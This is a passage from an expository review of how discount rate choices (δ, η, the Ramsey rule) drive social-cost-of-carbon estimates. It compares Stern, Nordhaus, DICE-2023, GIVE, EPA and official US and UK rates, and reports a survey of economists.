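Adding risk raises the loss by half a percentage point with the critics' values and by 7.4 points with Stern's. The worst outcomes come late, so they hardly count at a high discount rate. This comparison is a good answer to critics who attributed Stern's results to discounting alone, but not a good test of Weitzman's argument. PAGE2002 draws many of its inputs, including how steeply damage rises with temperature, from distributions whose fixed upper limits exclude the extreme possibilities that concerned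 him.

The same paper tests the higher η that Dasgupta wanted. If damage rises with the square of temperature, raising η from 1 to 2 reduces the estimated loss from 10.4% to 3.3%. If damage rises with the cube, the loss falls only from 33.3% to 29.1%, because the extra weight on very poor futures offsets most of the extra discounting.

### Attempts at reconciliation

The 2012 panel agreed on the Ramsey rule as a framework and on the theoretical case for declining rates, but not on how to choose δ and η. Some members still wanted market returns as a check on values chosen in other ways. According to Kelleher and Wagner, Weitzman moved towards Stern on δ, defending a value of zero in a 2012 paper.

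Millner and Heal assume that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about δ and η, and look for fair ways to combine their views. One method is to take a weighted sum of the different welfare functions. When growth is steady, the combined discount rate falls over time towards the lowest rate anyone recommends. This resembles Weitzman's averaging, but the weights represent each view's influence on a collective decision, not its probability of being correct. That partly answers the doubt Heal raised in 2008.

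Another method is to have each participant admit that they might change their mind. Someone who favours a δ of 2% today then gives some weight to the possibility of favouring 0.5% later. Over long periods, these possible changes make everyone's discount rate converge on the same number. In Millner's calculations, the range of recommended rates narrows substantially even if people change their minds only about once in 40 years.

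Millner and Heal conclude that long-run, risk-free discount rates should be very low. This doesn't rule out Nordhaus's position, because it doesn't settle the rate for the next few decades or how much to add for risk. Impatient participants might also reasonably object that the weighted sum lets the most patient ones determine the rate for the distant future.

Changes in interest rates create a practical problem for the market approach. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds was about −1% for much of 2021 and about 2% in 2024. A government that used the current yield as its discount rate would have valued a $1,000 loss a century away at about $2,700 at the 2021 yield and $135 at the 2024 yield.

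*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) uses a more stable method, basing the near-term rate on average real returns on ten-year Treasury bonds and on academic research. The rate then declines in line with Michael Bauer and Glenn Rudebusch's evidence on how uncertain future interest rates are. Each simulated future has its own growth path and, through the Ramsey rule, its own discount rates, so losses count for more in futures where people are poorer. The simulations therefore generate the correlation between damage and growth, and the analyst doesn't have to assume a figure like Weitzman's half-weight.

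## What model runs, surveys and government estimates show about the social cost of carbon

In Weitzman's two-period sum, the verdict on strong climate action depended on the discount rate. Full climate models add a great deal that the sum leaves out, such as the slow response of the oceans, but their results depend on the discount rate almost as heavily. In his 2007 review, Nordhaus ran DICE-2007 with three pairs of values and reported the best carbon price for 2015:

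| δ | η | Price per ton of carbon | Price per ton of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2 | $35 | $9.50 |
| 0.1% | 1 | $360 | $98 |
| 0.1% | 3 | $36 | $9.80 |

With Stern's values, DICE gives nearly the same price as the Stern Review, which Nordhaus put at about $350 per ton of carbon. Most of the tenfold gap therefore comes from discounting rather than differences between the models. But Stern's values for δ and η both differ from Nordhaus's, so this comparison doesn't show how much δ contributes. When DICE keeps Stern's near-zero δ of 0.1% but sets η to 3, the price drops to $36. Someone who gives future welfare almost full weight can therefore arrive at Nordhaus's carbon price, provided the economy keeps growing.

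Nordhaus didn't report a run with δ = 1.5% and η = 1, which would have isolated the effect of δ. The closest substitute is in *Calculating the Social Cost of Carbon*, where Hope and Newbery (2007) ran PAGE2002 with those values and found a social cost of $66 per ton of carbon ($18 per ton of CO2). Lowering only δ, to 0.1%, raised the social cost about fivefold, to $330 ($90 per ton of CO2).

### Stern's price and the path it belongs to

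The Review's headline figure was $85 per ton of CO2, or $312 per ton of carbon. Adjusted for inflation, that is the $350 Nordhaus cites. The Review's figure measures the damage from one more ton if the world does nothing about emissions, whereas Nordhaus's $35 is the price on the path he recommended. For a path that stabilises greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million, the Review's price was about $30 per ton of CO2, or $110 per ton of carbon. Comparing the two recommended paths reduces the gap from a factor of ten to between three and four.

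Hope's model gives some reason to distrust the Review's lower price of $30. Hope and Newbery found the same social cost, $43 per ton of carbon, with unchecked emissions and with emissions aimed at 550 parts per million of CO2. Even halving all future emissions left it unchanged. An extra ton traps less heat in an atmosphere that already holds a lot of CO2, but each bit of extra warming does more harm in a hotter world, and the two effects cancel out. Their runs used a δ of 1–3% and older climate science, so they don't refute the $30 figure, but they make it risky to rely heavily on the difference between $85 and $30.

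Nordhaus and Stern's team also gave conflicting accounts of what Hope's model shows about δ. Nordhaus reported that Stern's discounting raised Hope's estimate from $43 to $364 per ton of carbon. The Review's technical annex reported that restoring a higher δ cut the price by only a little over half, to $40.

Hope's text supports Nordhaus. The $43 is a price per ton of carbon, equal to $12 per ton of CO2, and it comes from runs in which δ varied between 1% and 3% and η between 0.5 and 1.5. The corresponding figure at δ = 0.1% is $330, close to Nordhaus's $364. The most likely explanation for the annex is that it mixed up units, comparing $40 per ton of carbon with $85 per ton of CO2. With both prices per ton of CO2, the fall would be from $85 to about $11, or 87%. The mix-up is an inference from the numbers, but none of Hope and Newbery's results suggests a fall of only half.

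These figures are all averages over 1,000 runs, and settling the argument about δ would still leave a wide range of defensible prices. At δ = 0.1%, the middle 90% of runs range from $65 to $870 per ton of carbon. At δ = 1.5% and η = 1, they range from $13 to $185, so the two ranges overlap. The results also depend on how much warming a doubling of CO2 causes. When Hope and Newbery replaced their assumption about this with two newer estimates, the $43 figure rose to $68 with one and $90 with the other.

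### Why Stern saw robustness and his critics did not

Critics charged that the conclusions of Stern's team depended on δ, and the team responded with tables of results for other values. With η = 1, raising δ from 0.1% to 1.5% cuts the permanent loss of consumption from 5.0% to 1.4% in the narrowest case, which leaves out direct harm to health and ecosystems. In the widest case, which includes that harm and stronger natural feedbacks, the loss falls from 14.4% to 4.2%.

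All these losses exceed Stern's 1% cost of action, so he read the tables as confirming his conclusion. Weitzman thought they showed something closer to the opposite of robustness, because changing one disputed parameter cut the estimated damage by about 70%.

Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007), in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*, widened the test. They started from the Review's central loss of about 11% and changed one assumption at a time:

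| Change | Effect on the loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| δ from 0.1% to 1.5% | −7.8 |
| η from 1 to 2 | −7.5 |
| Best guesses in place of the full range of risks | −7.6 |
| No risk of abrupt climatic catastrophe | −2.9 |
| Poor regions adapt as well as the EU from 2100 | −1.5 |
| Stronger natural feedbacks | +3.6 |
| Damage always rises with the cube of temperature | +23.3 |

Tol and Yohe (2006) blamed the Review's high losses partly on its assumption that vulnerability stays constant for centuries, but the adaptation row shows that relaxing this assumption barely changes the result. Tol and Yohe also accused the Review of counting risk twice. Dietz and colleagues replied that PAGE2002 probably understates risk, because it draws many of its ranges from other researchers' best guesses and so misses the uncertainty around each guess.

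No single change in the table brings the loss below 3%, and the team estimated that stabilising concentrations at 450–550 parts per million would prevent more than nine-tenths of it. Stern expected action to cost about 1%, so his conclusion holds if either parameter is changed alone. But Nordhaus wanted both δ = 1.5% and η = 2, and with those values the same team put the loss at 1.1% in a later reply to critics. Preventing nine-tenths of that loss is worth about 1%, so the benefits of action would roughly equal its cost.

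Nordhaus also objected that more than half of the Review's damages occur after 2800. PAGE2002 stops in 2200, and the Review assumed that warming would keep reducing output by the same percentage forever after that. When η = 1, only δ discounts such a loss, as in the wrinkle experiment. Counting from 2000, losses after 2200 have a total weight proportional to e^(−0.2), or 0.82, and losses after 2800 have a weight proportional to e^(−0.8), or 0.45, so about 55% of the post-2200 total comes after 2800. Losses before 2200 add little because they are still building up, so Nordhaus's claim is about right.

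Raising δ to 1.5% reduces the share of post-2200 losses that come after 2800 to about one part in 8,000. Hope and Newbery cite a calculation by Yohe in which 55% of the damage comes after 2200 at δ = 0.1%, 19% at 1% and 8% at 2%. The 55% figure is hard to reconcile with the Review's assumptions, which imply about nine-tenths.

### Nordhaus's model since 2007

The price in DICE has risen a great deal since the dispute began. In the 2023 version, described in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), the best price for 2020 is $50 per ton of CO2. The social cost is $66 if governments continue current policies. The 2007 version's price for 2015 was $9.50, or about $12 after adjusting for inflation.

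The discount rate in the model has fallen to about 4.5% in the near term. Barrage and Nordhaus add a risk premium of 2.5 percentage points to a risk-free return of 2%. The premium follows from their assumptions that the economy as a whole earns 5 points more than safe assets and that emissions cuts share half of the economy's risk. They also adjust for uncertain growth, which makes the rate decline over time.

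The Ramsey part of this rate, δ + ηg, is therefore only 2%. Stern's values would produce 2% if consumption grew by 1.9% a year, while Nordhaus's 2007 values would require growth of only 0.25%, which nobody expects. On the question they disputed in 2007, DICE has moved most of the way to Stern's position, and the remaining difference is mainly the premium for risk.

The risk premium depends on the assumption that investments in emissions cuts are half as risky as the economy as a whole. The near-term discount rate would be 2% if they carried none of the economy's risk and 7% if they carried all of it. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the evidence for the one-half figure is thin, yet it now affects the social cost of carbon more than any plausible disagreement about δ does.

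They also ran the model at constant discount rates, which makes it possible to compare DICE with other recent estimates at the same rate. One set comes from the GIVE model in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022), and another from the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 report. All prices are per ton of CO2 emitted in 2020:

| Discount rate | DICE-2023 | GIVE | EPA |
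|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $485 | | |
| 1.5% | | $308 | $340 |
| 2% | $176 | $185 | $190 |
| 2.5% | | $118 | $120 |
| 3% | $87 | $80 | |
| 4% | $49 | | |
| 5% | $32 | | |

The rates for GIVE and the EPA are near-term rates that change over time, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. But the three estimates at 2% are within $14 of one another, so modellers who use the same discount rate now largely agree on the social cost of carbon.

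Recent estimates would still differ as much as Stern's and Nordhaus's did if they used the old discount rates. Interpolating between the rows for DICE-2023 gives a social cost of carbon of around $300 at Stern's 1.4% and a little under $30 at Nordhaus's 5.5%, again a factor of about ten. The gap between recent estimates is smaller because few economists still use a rate as high as 5.5%.

### Discounting and new damage estimates

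Estimates of the social cost of carbon have risen partly because of lower discount rates and partly because modellers assume more damage from warming. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that 3°C of warming reduces output by 3.1%, almost twice the figure in the 2016 version of DICE. That includes 1 percentage point for tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and half a percentage point as the modellers' own allowance for effects that nobody has measured well.

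At a constant 5%, close to Nordhaus's old rate, DICE-2023 puts the social cost of carbon at $32. That is more than twice the 2007 price after inflation, so most of the increase at that rate comes from higher damage estimates and other changes to the model. The lower rate raises the price from $32 to $50. In Nordhaus's own work, newer science has probably raised the price more than discounting has.

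The US government's official social cost of carbon in 2021 was $51 per ton of CO2 at a 3% discount rate. GIVE's preferred estimate, which uses a 2% rate, is 3.6 times as high. The lower discount rate explains more of this difference than GIVE's newer damage, climate and population estimates do. At 3%, GIVE's estimate is $80, so the newer inputs raise the figure by a factor of about 1.6, and moving from 3% to 2% raises it by a further factor of 2.3.

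GIVE's modellers chose δ and η to fit interest rates and growth forecasts. For the 2% discount rate, this gave δ = 0.2% and η = 1.24. These values are very close to Stern's, although market evidence had once been the main argument against values like his.

Estimates of climate damage could still rise substantially. One DICE-2023 run triples the damage from any given warming, in line with a literature survey by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, which raises the optimal carbon price for 2020 from $50 to $124. Cutting the discount rate from 4% to 2% raises the price more, from $49 to $176. Either change is enough to justify a 2°C limit under the model's cost–benefit analysis. With the standard settings, the optimal path leads to 2.6°C of warming by 2100.

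Yet under the standard settings, the best path is worth only slightly more than the 2°C path. In present value, the best path is worth $120 trillion more than current policies and the 2°C path $107 trillion more. The $13 trillion difference is about 0.2% of the present value of all future consumption. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their damage formula isn't suited to warming above 4°C, so the comparison gives almost no weight to the catastrophes that Weitzman wanted to insure against. A modest allowance for those catastrophes could easily outweigh the 0.2% difference.

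### Official rates

The US figures have changed with each administration. During Donald Trump's first term, federal agencies used prices of roughly $1 to $7 per ton of CO2, partly because they applied discount rates of 3% and 7% and partly because they counted only damage inside the United States. The Biden administration went back to counting global damage and used $51 per ton until the EPA published its 2023 estimates. That year the administration also issued general guidance that set a default discount rate of 2%.

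In January 2025 Trump disbanded the working group responsible for the $51 figure and withdrew its estimates. He also ordered the budget office to bring back its 2003 guidance, which uses discount rates of 3% and 7%. A $1,000 loss a century from now is worth about $135 today at 2%, $50 at 3% and $1 at 7%. In May 2025 the White House told agencies to leave the cost of greenhouse gas emissions out of their analyses unless a law requires it. No choice of δ and η leads to that policy, and even at a 5% discount rate DICE-2023 gives a price of $32.

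The British Treasury builds its discount rate from the Ramsey rule. Its 2003 *Green Book*, the manual for appraising public spending, used δ = 1.5%, η = 1 and growth of 2%, which give the 3.5% that *Comparing Time Present with Time Future* reports as the British rate. Stern was working at the Treasury when he wrote the Review, but his δ of 0.1% was lower than the manual's 1.5%, which Nordhaus also used.

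The Treasury, however, attributed 1 point of its 1.5% to the risk of catastrophe and only 0.5 points to a preference for the present. After the Review, it advised officials to try leaving out the 0.5 points when a project would do large and irreversible harm to later generations. The 2003 rate also declines, from 3.5% in the first 30 years to 1% after 300, so a £1,000 loss a century from now is worth about £50 today.

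In 2009 the British government stopped valuing carbon emissions using estimates of the damage they cause. It now values them at the cost of meeting its climate targets, and in 2021 it set a central value of £241 per ton of CO2 for 2020. The discount rate on future damage can affect that figure only through Parliament's choice of target.

### What the experts recommend

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje asked more than 200 economists who had published on discounting what discount rate governments should use for very long-term projects. They also asked for each economist's δ, η and growth forecast, and the highest and lowest rates they would accept.

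| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| η | 1.35 | 1 |
| Growth | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.3% | 2% |

The most common answer for δ was zero and the median η was 1, both of which favour Stern. The median recommended rate was also much closer to his 1.4% than to Nordhaus's 5.5%. More than three-quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable, and over 90% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

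Putting the mean values into the Ramsey rule gives 3.4%, well above the mean recommendation of 2.3%. Many respondents evidently didn't get their rate from the formula alone, and may have allowed for uncertainty or for the growing scarcity of nature. The survey is good evidence of what specialists would accept as a compromise, but it can't show that 2% is correct, for the reason the 2012 panel gave for refusing to treat disagreements about values as probabilities.

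The same researchers later put similar questions to moral philosophers. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), they found that the two groups' recommendations lead to similar policies, although the philosophers justified theirs differently.

In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020), Martin Hänsel and colleagues ran DICE with each economist's pair of values for δ and η. The optimal path kept warming within 2°C for about three-quarters of the pairs, and within 1.5°C for about a third. In Nordhaus's 2016 version of the model, the optimal path led to about 3.5°C of warming.

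Discounting doesn't explain all of that change, because Hänsel's team also updated the climate equations, adopted Howard and Sterner's higher damage estimates, and let emissions fall faster than Nordhaus does. Barrage and Nordhaus assume a limit on how quickly governments can cut emissions, and under that limit they consider limiting warming to 1.5°C infeasible at any discount rate.
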